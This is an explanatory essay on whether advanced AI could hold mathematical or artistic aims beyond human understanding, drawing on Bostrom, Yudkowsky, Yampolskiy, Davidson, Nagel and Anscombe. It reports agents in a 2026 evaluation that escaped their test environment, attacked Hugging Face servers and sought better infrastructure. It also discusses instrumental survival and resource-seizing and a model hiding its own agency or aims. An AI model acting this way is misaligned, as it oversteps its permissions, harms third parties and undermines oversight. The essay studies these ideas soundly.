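# Whether advanced AI could pursue mathematical or artistic aims that humans cannot understand

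## What it means for an AI system to have an aim

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write proofs, paint pictures and compose music when people ask them to. A separate question is whether a more advanced system could pursue mathematics or art for its own sake, in a form that humans cannot understand. This question is partly philosophical, because the answer depends on what it takes to have an aim and to understand someone else's. The usual example is an AI that sets out to settle P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science.

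The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made an early guess about what an intelligent machine would want in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), his book on minds, music and formal logic. He speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence and a temperament to go with it. If invited to play, it might answer, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." He thought that real intelligence depends on an ability to jump out of whatever system one is working in, and that nobody could confine a program with that ability to chess.

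The guess that beating the chess champion would require general intelligence turned out wrong. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and could do nothing except play chess, as Howlett recalls in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, had declared the prediction disproved even earlier, after a match that Kasparov won. He observed that Deep Blue had no idea of strategy and could not answer what checkmate is; it could only generate a very good next move. Because Deep Blue lacked general intelligence, it could not test whether general intelligence would bring preferences of its own.

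The bored chess program that Hofstadter described in 1979 wanted something that readers might want too. By 2023 his worry had changed. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* reproduces part of an interview in which he feared that humanity would soon be a very small phenomenon beside something far more intelligent, "as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches".

### Final aims, instrumental aims and assigned tasks

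A *final aim* is something a system pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental aim* is something it pursues to serve another aim. An *assigned task* is what people tell a system to do, which may differ from the system's final aims.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the example of an AI whose sole fundamental goal is to calculate decimal places of pi indefinitely. Calculating the digits is its final aim. Getting more memory and faster processors would be instrumental aims, and so would survival, since the AI can't calculate if someone switches it off. Humans also have instrumental aims that they would be unlikely to list among the things they care about, such as filing a tax return (Bostrom's example). If a teacher asks an ordinary program for the first thousand digits of pi, however, that is an assigned task, and it doesn't show what aims the program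 has, or whether it has any.

Different kinds of aim may produce the same work. One mathematician may prove a lemma because she finds it beautiful, another because he needs it for a grant application, and a third because her supervisor asked. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, once suggested that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might take over all the Earth's resources to build computers. In this example, solving the hypothesis is an assigned task and building the computers is an instrumental aim. The program could act the same way whether its aim was to settle the hypothesis or only to win its makers' approval for settling it.

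A real case on a smaller scale occurred in 2026, when OpenAI, one of the companies that build the leading AI models, ran an evaluation that gave a large group of agents (AI systems that act over many steps with little supervision) hacking exercises that by mistake had no legitimate solution. According to METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risk and investigated the episode, hundreds of agents broke out of their test environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said afterwards that the agents had also worked hard to get themselves better internet infrastructure because they reasoned that it might be useful in general. The exercises were the assigned task, and getting better infrastructure was an instrumental aim. The agents' conduct does not show whether any final aim lay behind it.

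### How people train a language model

Most of the systems at issue today are language models, whose behaviour nobody writes line by line. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In the first stage of training, a program runs a huge amount of human writing through the model and computes a penalty for each prediction, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 1.61 if that probability was 20 percent and about 0.11 if it was 90 percent. The program repeatedly shifts each number slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers or carries out tasks, a grader scores the results, and the program shifts the numbers to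 make high-scoring outputs more likely. The grader may be a person, another model that imitates people's ratings, or an automatic check, such as whether a proof passes. Developers choose the texts and the grader, but nobody enters an aim at any stage, and the procedure keeps whatever settings of the numbers happen to predict and score well.

Suppose the grader is a proof checker. A model that scores well might have acquired an interest in true theorems, an interest in whatever the checker accepts, a wish to do what its developers want, or only many proof-writing habits with no aim behind them. All of these earn the same score as long as the checker makes no mistakes. Deep Blue's aim was easier to identify because its engineers wrote the function that rated chess positions, and the program searched for moves that led to highly rated ones. A language model's grader is separate from the model,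 and nobody copies the grader's standard into it. Developers can type an instruction to be helpful, but the model processes it like any other text, and in this report's terms the instruction is an assigned task.

Bostrom anticipated part of this difficulty. He noted that a goal may be compatible in principle with a given level of intelligence without being easy for a builder to install. He also thought that an AI with a simple goal, such as computing pi, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This is plausible for a program that people write by hand, but less clear for a trained model, because a developer who rewarded it for printing digits of pi would face the same doubt about what it had learnt to pursue.

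### Two tests for having an aim

In everyday speech, people attribute aims loosely. Bostrom's examples of loose talk are saying that a car did not want to start and that a vending machine is taking a long time to think about someone's hot chocolate. There are two stricter standards for deciding whether a system has an aim, and they sometimes give different results.

On the *prediction test*, a system has an aim if we can predict its behaviour better by assuming it has that aim than by using rival descriptions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a well-known view of this kind, called the intentional stance. The car that seems reluctant to start fails the test, because a flat battery explains everything it does. Deep Blue passes for the aim of winning at chess, because a spectator who assumes it is trying to win can predict that it will not give away its queen for nothing, which she could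 hardly work out from a circuit diagram.

On the *steering test*, a system has an aim if something inside it represents a target and that representation steers what the system does. A language model that can describe an AI computing pi forever presumably represents that aim somewhere, but this is not enough for the model to have the aim itself. Researchers can test for steering by changing the representation, leaving the rest of the system alone, and seeing whether the behaviour turns towards the new target. Bostrom suggests a similar condition when he writes that an agent's motivations may need to be "functionally integrated" with its decision-making. Deep Blue is hard to classify on this test. Numerical ratings of positions steered its moves, but if Davis is right that the program could not have told anyone what checkmate is, it is doubtful whether those ratings represented winning.

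The tests can give different results for the model with the proof checker. Until the checker makes an error, "it wants true theorems" and "it wants whatever passes" yield the same predictions, so the prediction test cannot distinguish them. Someone who accepts only that test may reply that there is not yet a fact about which description is right. On the steering test, there could already be such a fact inside the network, even if nobody has found it. Conversely, Bostrom allows for a system that pursues goals effectively but is so alien in its makeup that it contains no clear counterpart to beliefs and desires. Such a system could easily pass the prediction test even if investigators could not find what steers it.

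If no human can state an aim, no human can use it to predict what a system will do. The prediction test would therefore exclude such aims by definition, unless it allowed a better-informed predictor, perhaps another AI. The steering test does not exclude them, since a representation can steer a system even if nobody can read it. That makes the steering test the better definition for this subject, though it is much harder to apply than the prediction test, which an observer can run without examining the system's internals.

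### P versus NP

Solutions are often easier to check than to find. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *The P versus NP Problem* illustrates this with a shy guest looking for someone she knows at a big party. If the host tells her that she must know Rose, the lady next to the dessert tray, she can confirm it with a glance. Without the hint, she has to search the whole room.

Given a list of whole numbers and a target, one can ask whether some of the numbers add up exactly to the target. For the list 14, 23, 31, 47, 58, 66 and the target 120, the answer is yes, because 23 + 31 + 66 = 120. Anyone can check this with one addition. Finding it by naive search takes more work, because each number is either in or out of the sum, so six numbers have 2^6 = 64 subsets and sixty have 2^60, or about 10^18. A computer that tries a billion subsets per second would need about 36 years to try all the subsets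 of sixty numbers. Each further number on the list doubles the search time but adds at most one number to the sum that a checker has to do.

However, a program can do better than naive search. Ryan Williams of MIT, quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, counts this problem, called subset sum, among those with faster methods. One method splits the sixty numbers into two lists of thirty, computes the roughly one billion possible sums for each list, sorts them, and looks for a pair, one from each list, that adds up to the target. This is feasible on a modern computer. But with 120 numbers, each half has 2^60 possible sums, as many as naive search has to check for sixty numbers. If the numbers are short, a program can also keep a table of the totals it can reach, but this helps much less when the numbers have dozens of digits.

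Computer scientists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast method can solve. NP is the class of problems for which, whenever the answer is yes, a fast method can confirm a proposed solution. Everything in P is also in NP, and P versus NP is the question of whether everything in NP is also in P. Subset sum is one of thousands of "NP-complete" problems, any of which would serve equally well as a test case. As Karp explains in *P Versus NP*, a fast method for any one of them could be turned into a fast method for everything else in NP.

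Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but proving it would require ruling out every fast method, including those nobody has thought of. Even if P and NP differ, the hard problems might not take exponential time, as naive search does, because some growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the stronger conjecture that some of these problems do take exponential time. OpenAI claimed in October 2026 that an internal AI system had disproved it. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, points out that a disproof would not establish that P equals NP, and that independent examination of the claim was still under way.

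P versus NP was still publicly unsolved on 28 November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported speculation about what AI companies might be holding back. AI systems had by then solved a closely related problem. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a proof that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. According to *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), researchers had regarded that problem as a "warmup" for P versus NP since the late 1970s. It is still a separate problem, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* makes clear, and solving it leaves P versus NP open.

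### Being told to solve a problem and choosing to

These results are evidence of what AI systems can do, but hardly any evidence of what they want. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and described how he had directed the investigation. Other mathematicians were still scrutinising the proof. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* quotes him as writing that Claude, Anthropic's language model, "far outpaced me near the finish line". But a person steered the work towards that problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) likewise credits mathematicians at OpenAI with the result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. People already valued both problems, which, like P versus NP, are among the seven for which the Clay Institute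 has offered a million dollars each since 2000.

An AI system told to settle P versus NP might produce a proof that no one can follow, but that would not make the system's aims any easier or harder to understand. Only a system that would choose the problem unprompted, over other options, bears directly on whether AI could have mathematical aims beyond human understanding. A system that has only ever worked on assigned tasks might still have such a preference, just as an employee may have a passion that her job never lets her show.

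Even if an AI chose to work on P versus NP unprompted, its aim would be hard to infer. A proof that P equals NP might not come with a practical method, but if it did, the method would be useful to almost anyone. Scientific American's *The Most Important Unsolved Problem in Computer Science* lists among the consequences breaking most online-security systems and, in effect, solving the other six prize problems, since finding a proof of reasonable length is itself a problem whose solutions are quick to check. An AI that cared only about making paperclips would have a reason to look for such a method. So an AI that chose to work on the problem might be pursuing an instrumental aim that humans could understand. Computing digits of pi far past the few dozen that any practical purpose needs would be better evidence of a final aim.

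## Five things "unintelligible" can mean

The claim that an advanced AI's pursuits would be unintelligible could mean any of five things, which differ greatly in how much humans would know. Humans might know what the AI was after but be unable to predict its steps, or be unable to follow what it produced. They might be able to say what it wanted without seeing why anyone would want it. It might also be that no human could state the aim at all, or that nobody would notice the AI was pursuing anything.

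| Kind | What humans know | What humans lack |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen method | The aim | The ability to predict the steps |
| Unfollowable result | The aim | The ability to follow what the system produces |
| Pointless-seeming aim | The aim, in words they understand | Any sense of why anyone would want it |
| Inexpressible aim | Perhaps that the system is pursuing something | Any concept, present or learnable, that would let them state what it is |
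| Unrecognised pursuit | Perhaps everything the system visibly does | Any awareness that it is pursuing something |

The kinds can overlap. A system with a pointless-seeming aim may also use methods that nobody foresees.

### A chess move and a million-page proof

A grandmaster who loses to a chess engine knows the engine's goal but could not have predicted its moves. In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) defines unpredictability as our inability to predict precisely and consistently what a system will do, even if we know its final goals. He notes that even Deep Blue's developers did not know which move it would make on each turn.

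Yampolskiy also offers a proof that any system smarter than every human must be unpredictable. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, he reasons, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the assumption. At most this shows that no unaided person could predict every decision. A beginner can often tell that a chess engine will recapture a queen, and anyone can predict a simple chess program's moves by running a second copy of it. Yampolskiy accepts that people can predict better than chance. He also quotes the website Arbital's remark that when a program is sufficiently intelligent, we become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome.

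An unforeseen move may be clear afterwards. A companion paper, *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019), describes a hypothetical chess system that explains why it sacrificed its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves. A player who works through those moves will understand the sacrifice, though she would never have found it herself.

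By contrast, seeing a million-page proof about P versus NP would not be enough to understand it. A mathematician who read ten pages a day would need about 274 years to finish. A thousand mathematicians could divide the pages and finish in a hundred days, but each would have read only a thousandth of the argument. Conceptual difficulty could also be an obstacle. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy suggests that one could measure an algorithm by the least intelligence needed to design or understand it, instead of by the steps or memory it uses. By analogy, a ten-page proof might be harder to understand than a million-page proof made entirely of easy steps, if the shorter proof depended on an idea that no human could grasp.

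In both cases, someone who had not read a page of the proof could still say what it was for. Settling P versus NP is a fully intelligible aim, and some mathematicians pursue it purely out of curiosity, so the standard example shows at most that humans could be unable to follow a result. A system able to write such a proof may also be able to think of problems that no human could state, but those problems would then be the example of an unintelligible aim, rather than P versus NP.

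### Aims that are easy to state

In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls (1999) imagines a man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems but enjoys only counting blades of grass. Few people could follow his mathematics, though everyone understands why he does it. It is hard to see why he would want to count grass, even though anyone could do it. The mathematics is an instrumental aim and the counting is a final aim, so an observer who looked only at his most difficult work would miss the aim that is hard to understand. Similarly, an AI could prove deep theorems for some ordinary reason, such as getting more computers, while the thing it wanted for its own sake was trivial.

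In the parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a species with an aim that seems pointless. The creatures care above all about making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. They approve of heaps of 23 and 29. An early leader proclaimed a heap of 91 correct, and it took them centuries to see that he was wrong. Later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, which ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19. The creatures cannot say what makes a heap correct, but a reader can work out that the number of pebbles has to be prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself. Neither 91 (7 × 13) nor 1,957 (19 × 103) is prime.

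So the pebble-sorters' aim fits in one sentence and still seems pointless. Their case also shows that one can have an aim without being able to state it. Outsiders may do better, though not always immediately. One reader said in the comments that he had not noticed the primes until another commenter mentioned them. A third commenter argued that a superintelligent AI would easily spot the rule even if the pebble-sorters never did. If humans had an aim like this, an AI might be able to tell them what it was.

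Knowing where the aim came from would not help much either. Yudkowsky suggests that the passion for heaps may have begun as an accident of sexual selection, or that more powerful minds may have made the creatures as a work of art. A biologist could establish which was true and still not want to sort pebbles.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares return to the idea in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with birdlike aliens who feel that a nest is correct only if it contains a prime number of stones. In *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to the book, one of the birds compares this feeling to a sense of humour. Good jokes have some complicated property in common, and an alien could learn to calculate which jokes have it. The alien would then sort jokes as we do, but it would not find the funny ones delightful. Humans can likewise check any nest by counting its stones, and they lack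 only the delight. Yudkowsky and Soares use the birds to argue for the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final aim, but one can accept the comparison with humour without accepting the thesis.

"Pointless-seeming" is a rather unstable label because it depends on which people exist. If Rawls's grass counter were a real person, one human would see the point of counting grass. Number theorists already find primes fascinating, and some people memorise digits of pi for fun, so they may be partway to sympathising with a pebble-sorter or with Bostrom's pi-calculating AI. Aims of this kind are strange to us, but we can clearly understand them.

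In the comments on the parable, one reader found it hard to believe that a species with computers had failed to discover such a simple rule. Another replied that readers would have missed a more complicated one. That is a fair defence of the story, but it means that no parable of this sort could present an aim that its readers cannot understand, because the author has to choose a rule that they can find.

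### Minds that explore invented universes

Novelists face the same difficulty. In Iain M. Banks's *Excession* (1996), the most intelligent beings are spaceships called Minds. *What Is It Like to Be a Superintelligent Machine?* (2026), by the science journalist John Horgan, describes how they have invented a mathematical language for imagining and exploring an endless variety of worlds. This is far less strange than sorting pebbles, because people also invent worlds in mathematics, games and novels, often for their own sake. What the Minds find there would be unfollowable for humans, but the general aim is familiar.

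Whether the Minds also have an inexpressible aim depends on how precise a statement of an aim has to be. "Exploring imaginary universes" describes roughly what a Mind is doing, as "making sculptures" does for a sculptor, but not which universes a Mind would think worth exploring. "A prime number of pebbles" is much more precise, because a human can use it to judge any heap without consulting a pebble-sorter. A reasonable standard is that people can state an aim if their statement lets them distinguish, at least in principle, what would satisfy it from what would not. Without some such standard, no aim could be inexpressible, since "it wants whatever it wants" would count as a statement of every aim.

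By this standard, the wish to explore imaginary universes is expressible. A Mind's preference for one universe over another might not be, if it depended on features that humans could never acquire concepts for. The passage Horgan quotes from the novel cannot settle this. Banks conveys the joy of the Minds' discovery by comparing it to escaping from a stuffy grey box onto a mountain top, but he does not describe any of the universes there.

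Horgan also recalls the film *Her*, in which an AI called Samantha leaves her human boyfriend for a place she says is "not of the physical world". This comes closer to an inexpressible aim, but only because the script never describes the place, and a fictional character's word is not evidence that such aims are possible. Horgan guesses that a godlike computer at the end of time would ask why anything exists, which is a question humans can easily state, even if nobody can answer it.

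A pursuit can go unrecognised even if its aim would be easy to state once somebody noticed it. A walker who came across piles of 23 and 29 pebbles on a beach might not notice that both numbers are prime. An AI that writes business reports might choose among equally good wordings so that every paragraph has a prime number of letters. Its readers would get good reports and would have no reason to count the letters.

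People may also recognise a pursuit whose aim they cannot state, which is the reverse of missing one whose aim they could state in a sentence. Another passage that Yampolskiy quotes from Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine with hard metal pipes and superconducting cables. If we found one, we could infer that someone had designed it for a purpose without knowing what the purpose was.

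### How other classifications divide the subject

Yampolskiy distinguishes between unpredictable, unexplainable and incomprehensible AI. His unpredictability is the same as an unforeseen method, but his other two categories are harder to match. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it can be both completely accurate and comprehensible, and incomprehensible if no human can completely understand any completely accurate explanation of it. Taken literally, the two definitions are almost the same, since an explanation that no human can completely understand is not comprehensible to humans. They seem to differ in emphasis, with unexplainability concerning the explanations an AI can give and incomprehensibility concerning what people can understand.

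He illustrates unexplainability with a neural network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide whether to approve a mortgage. If the network reports all hundred facts and its internal weights, the explanation is accurate but useless. If it reports only the two most important facts, the explanation is understandable but inaccurate, because the other ninety-eight also contributed. In both cases, people understand the system's purpose, which is to help the bank judge whether the applicant will repay the loan.

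Complete accuracy is a demanding standard, and Yampolskiy acknowledges that humans often fail to meet it too, for instance when explaining how they recognise a face. We regularly understand why people act without a complete account of what happened in their brains. The decisions he calls unexplainable therefore include many that we would ordinarily say we understood, and they far outnumber unfollowable results.

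However, Yampolskiy's classification has no place for an aim that seems pointless. If someone asks why the grass counter went to the park, the answer that he wanted to count the grass is true and easy to understand, but the person asking may still be puzzled. The classification also leaves out unrecognised pursuits, because it starts from decisions that people want to predict or have explained, and nobody asks for an explanation of something they have not noticed.

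A more recent paper, *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026), classifies the ways an AI might be alien. It distinguishes alien capabilities, alien goals and ideas that humans were unlikely to think of, then adds a stronger possibility of its own. Its example of alien capability is *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that AI surpasses humans in some respects without being comparable to them on a single scale. But capability alone does not make an aim harder to understand, as the chess engine shows. Pachocki also warns that we cannot assume an AI holds human principles or generalises from them as a human would, and he expects some AI agents to pursue objectives of their own.

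Pierucci and colleagues class as alien any goals that diverge from human intentions but that humans can still describe. That puts an AI that wants power in the same category as one that wants heaps with a prime number of pebbles. The two may be equally dangerous, but people easily understand the desire for power. The category also includes the "Shoggoth" hypothesis, which holds that a language model has its own agency and only plays the part of a friendly assistant. If this were true, the model could have an ordinary aim that people failed to recognise because they were paying attention to the assistant.

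The unlikely ideas come from *The Alien Space of Science* by Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026). They broke down 16,068 papers about language models into 273 recurring "idea atoms", such as a technique or a training objective. They trained one model to score how plausibly a set of atoms would appear together in a paper, and another to score how close the set was to what existing authors had worked on. Their program ranked all 3,353,896 possible sets of three atoms and kept the 300 that best combined high plausibility with low closeness. In a separate test, they used only papers published before 2025 to build the system and selected less than 1 percent of the candidates. Combinations from 2025 papers appeared in this selection at 35.9 times the rate expected by chance.

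These ideas are alien only in the sense that few researchers were in a position to propose them. Artiles and colleagues say such ideas may look obvious in hindsight, and researchers did publish the 2025 combinations. Of the five kinds of unintelligibility, these ideas are closest to an unforeseen method. An unfollowable proof, by contrast, would still be impossible to follow after the AI had presented it.

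Pierucci and colleagues raise the stronger possibility that a language model may represent and use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations. Researchers might be able to locate such a representation, measure when it is active and alter it to see how the model's behaviour changes, without being able to say what it represents. Similarly, they might be able to study an inexpressible aim in these ways without being able to say what the aim is.

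However, an AI could use a distinction that humans cannot express without having an aim that they cannot express. A chess engine might rate positions by a feature that no human could name, but its aim would still be to win. An aim would be inexpressible only if the unnamed feature were part of the aim itself and humans could never learn the concept. A xeno-representation does not have to meet that second condition. It is a representation for which human interpreters have no adequate concept available, and that can change. For example, nobody had the concept of an NP-complete problem before the 1970s, and students now learn it in an afternoon.

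## Whether an aim can lie beyond all human understanding

Some philosophers would say that the idea of an inexpressible aim is incoherent, given what makes something a thought at all. Donald Davidson (1973) made the best-known argument in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, where he attacked the view that people from distant cultures, or scientists before and after a scientific revolution, might organise the world with concepts that have no counterparts in ours. He did not discuss machines, but if his argument works, it applies to them as well.

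### Davidson's argument against untranslatable thought

The argument has five steps:

1. A wholly alien system of concepts would require a language that we could not translate at all.
2. To recognise something as a language without translating it, we would need some other mark of being a language.
3. The proposed marks either assume that we can already translate some of it or come down to its sentences being largely true.
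4. We do not understand what it is for sentences to be true apart from translating them into a language we know.
5. So we cannot make sense of a wholly alien system of concepts.

Davidson ties concepts to languages because he thinks nobody could lose the ability to speak a language and still be able to think. He ties wants and intentions to language too. In his example, someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright must intend to present herself as believing it, and it is hard to see how we could attribute so specific an intention to her without translating her words. Davidson admits that this argument remains obscure without a fuller account of how translation and attitudes are related.

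A quicker argument is that any evidence that we can't interpret an activity is also evidence that the activity isn't speech. Davidson believes the conclusion but won't rest his case on this argument, because it comes close to defining a language as whatever we can translate. We can also have evidence of something like language before anyone translates it. Pierucci and colleagues mention sperm whales, whose calls combine in structured ways that depend on context, although much of what the calls do remains unknown. But this structure doesn't show that a whale is asserting anything.

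Davidson considers two ways to recognise a language other than by translating it. The first proposal is that a language organises reality or experience. But organising a closet means arranging the things in it. If alien words organise things, we have to be able to say which things, and then we have begun to translate. The second proposal is that a language, or the theory its speakers hold, fits the evidence. Davidson replies that a theory that fitted all possible evidence, past, present and future, would simply be true, so an alien system would have to be "largely true but not translatable".

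To show that we can't understand this description, he turns to the logician Alfred Tarski. According to Tarski, a satisfactory theory of truth for a language must use a translation of each sentence to state when that sentence is true. For German, one such statement is that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. If nobody could translate a language, we would have nothing to write after "if and only if".

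An interpreter might offer a way round this. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson answers that we would have to know that the Saturnian was translating, and if he told us so, we would start to wonder whether we had understood him correctly. This seems too hasty, because if the Saturnian had correctly interpreted a thousand conversations in languages we could check, we would have decent grounds for believing him about Plutonian. A moderately advanced AI could build up the same kind of record before it reported on a more advanced one.

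Even if all five steps hold, Davidson's argument excludes only a complete failure of translation, which leaves open the possibility of particular aims that humans cannot express. Davidson accepts that a language may contain predicates that match nothing in another language. He says we can be clear about such breakdowns when they are local enough for successful translation to surround them. An AI that discussed chess and tax returns in plain English but had one aim that nobody could translate would be an example. Because language models learn from human writing, this example describes them more realistically than a wholly alien speaker would.

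Davidson raises a difficulty about recognising such an aim. Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend admires the "yawl". She may have mistaken one kind of boat for the other, or she may use the word differently, and you can only decide by assuming that she is right about most other things. Similarly, an AI that praised proofs in which we saw no beauty might have a concept that we lack, or it might apply our concept of beauty strangely. Davidson thinks that no principle or evidence can force a choice between these descriptions. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004), a paper in the journal *Ratio*, argues that he equivocates when he infers from the absence of untranslatable languages that there are no alternative systems of concepts.

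### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). According to *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward 2009), the reply depends on a comparison with people who never pass a mental age of nine. Such people cannot understand many mathematical truths, because they lack the concepts and nobody could teach them. If one of them reasoned as Davidson does and concluded that it makes no sense to speak of truths beyond their concepts, he would be wrong, because we know some of those truths. Nagel then imagines beings who stand to us as we stand to these people. A review of the book in *The New York Review of Books* similarly compares us to a dog, which cannot understand calculus, and suggests that we may be unable to grasp the concepts of a more advanced physics.

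Nagel disputes the fourth step, the claim that we have no grasp of truth beyond what we can translate. He thinks general ideas such as truth and existence cover things that our more specific concepts do not. A nine-year-old can say "there are truths about numbers that I will never understand", and his sentence is true even though he can't give an example.

The reply also relies on a case that Davidson mentions in passing but sets aside, in which translation works in only one direction. We can translate what the nine-year-olds say, but they can't translate everything we say. An AI could be in our position, able to translate everything humans say into its own terms while having some thoughts that couldn't be translated into ours. We would have no doubt that it was using a language, because it could talk to us in our own.

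Edward thinks Nagel has not made his case. Nagel explains why it is natural to reject the disputed premise but never addresses Davidson's argument for it, which appeals to Tarski. Edward compares this to attacking determinism by explaining why people find free will intuitive. The comparison seems a little unfair to the example of the nine-year-old. If the reasoning leads him to the false conclusion that his language can express every truth, it contains a mistake, even if no one has found it.

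Edward also offers Davidson a better answer. A child who knows the rules of chess sees a player resign and asks why. The players tell her that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves and show her on the board, but she can't follow. Further tests show that she understands forced wins only in simple positions. She has every concept that the explanation uses, such as king and move, but still can't understand it. Davidson could similarly accept that superior beings know truths we could never grasp, but insist that our language can express all of them, even though we wouldn't understand the translations.

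This answer covers the nine-year-olds only if someone could build the mathematics they can't learn out of concepts they already have. This may be possible, because mathematicians can define almost everything they study, from fractions to curved spaces, using only logic and the single relation "is a member of". The definitions can be very long, but a bright child can grasp what it is to be a member of a group. An aim to prove a particular statement is therefore less likely than most to be inexpressible. An aim to find deep theorems could be harder to state, since the logical definitions don't show which theorems are deep. Art has no comparable basic vocabulary, so this defence of Davidson doesn't extend to artistic aims.

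The chess example also suggests another kind of aim, one that people could state in ordinary words but only in a sentence too long and intricate for anyone to hold in mind. They could still use the sentence, perhaps by having a computer check an outcome against each clause.

### A saucer of mud and a silent radio

Davidson and Nagel disagree about which thoughts we could understand. Elizabeth Anscombe raises a similar problem about wants in *Intention* (1957), where she imagines a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. If we ask what for, he says he doesn't want it for anything. Anscombe thinks we would then try to find out what he sees in it. Perhaps the mud is a symbol of something, or he finds it delightful, or he would like something to call his own. If he rejects every such suggestion and insists that he merely wants it, we no longer know what he means by "want".

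*On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes Anscombe's two conditions. A person must "see what he wants under the aspect of some good", and the good he has in mind "must really be one of the many forms of good". He may be mistaken in thinking that the object has it. The good needn't be moral, and pleasure is enough. Anscombe can make sense even of Milton's Satan, who makes evil his good, because he can say that doing so keeps his will unconquered. An answer of the right kind ends the questioning, since nobody asks why a person would want something enjoyable.

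Rawls's grass counter passes the test easily because he enjoys counting, and the birds pass because they delight in nests with a prime number of stones. Almost anything could pass if whoever wants it can say something in its favour.

In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), Warren Quinn describes a man who tries to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else, and turning on radios serves no further purpose for him. Quinn argues that a state like this gives the man no reason to turn on radios, and that wants give reasons only if they involve seeing something good in their objects. His conclusion is about reasons and doesn't settle whether the man has an aim or only a disposition.

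That depends on details that Quinn leaves out. If the man's hand shot out whenever he passed a silent radio, and he did nothing else, he would have a reflex like the knee jerk. But if he walked to the shop to replace a flat battery, or picked a lock to reach a radio in the next room, he would pass the prediction test, and presumably the steering test as well. He would still see no good in what he does, but getting radios to play would be a final aim of his.

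Anscombe calls trying to get something the primitive sign of wanting it, although she applies this only to creatures with sensation. A follower could say that the radio man, or an AI that behaved like him, doesn't want anything in the full sense. That may well be right, but his neighbours would have the same reasons to keep their radios away from him whether or not he wants anything in that sense.

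The harder case is an AI that does answer, but with a word that humans can't translate. Suppose it says that it makes certain patterns because they are "florn", and other AIs of its kind find this a complete explanation. Anscombe's second condition requires florn to be a real form of good. Humans would not recognise it as one, but Nagel's example makes it risky to conclude that it isn't, because people with a mental age of nine might see no good in an elegant proof. "Florn" might also be an empty sound that training had attached to a disposition like the radio man's. Someone who knew only that the AIs accepted the word as an answer could not tell which was true.

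### More properties than descriptions

A mathematical argument by Pierucci and colleagues bears on whether such concepts could exist. It compares the possible distinctions among a model's internal states with the distinctions anyone could describe.

At any point in its calculations, a model is in an internal state, which is a list of numbers called activations. A property here means any set of possible states. For example, the property of representing Paris is the set of all states in which the model represents Paris. A description is a finite string of symbols in English, mathematics or computer code. All such strings can go on a numbered list, with shorter strings first and strings of equal length in alphabetical order. Mathematicians call a collection countable if its members can go on a numbered list, so the describable properties are countable.

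If there are infinitely many possible states, their properties cannot all be put in a numbered list, as Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century. Given any such list, we can match each property with a different state, then define a new property that each matched state has exactly when it lacks the property matched with it. The new property differs from every property on the list for at least one state, so the list is incomplete. Finite descriptions can all be put in a numbered list, so some properties have no finite description.

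The reasoning is sound, but it holds for any infinite collection of states, so it doesn't show anything special about AI. If we treat the temperature of a cup of tea as a number with endless decimal places, there are also properties of tea temperatures that nobody could describe, and we don't conclude that tea is alien to us. The same limit applies to any AI that communicates in finite strings of symbols, since it can describe only countably many properties, however intelligent it is.

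A real network stores its activations with limited precision, so it has only finitely many states. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this and say that for real networks the gap concerns the length of descriptions. If there are N states, there are 2^N properties, and one can describe any of them by listing which states have it. Such lists can be too long to write down. Ten activations stored in eight bits each have 2^80 possible states, or about 10^24. Describing an arbitrary property of those states this way takes one bit per state, or about 150 billion terabytes, and most properties have no description that is much shorter.

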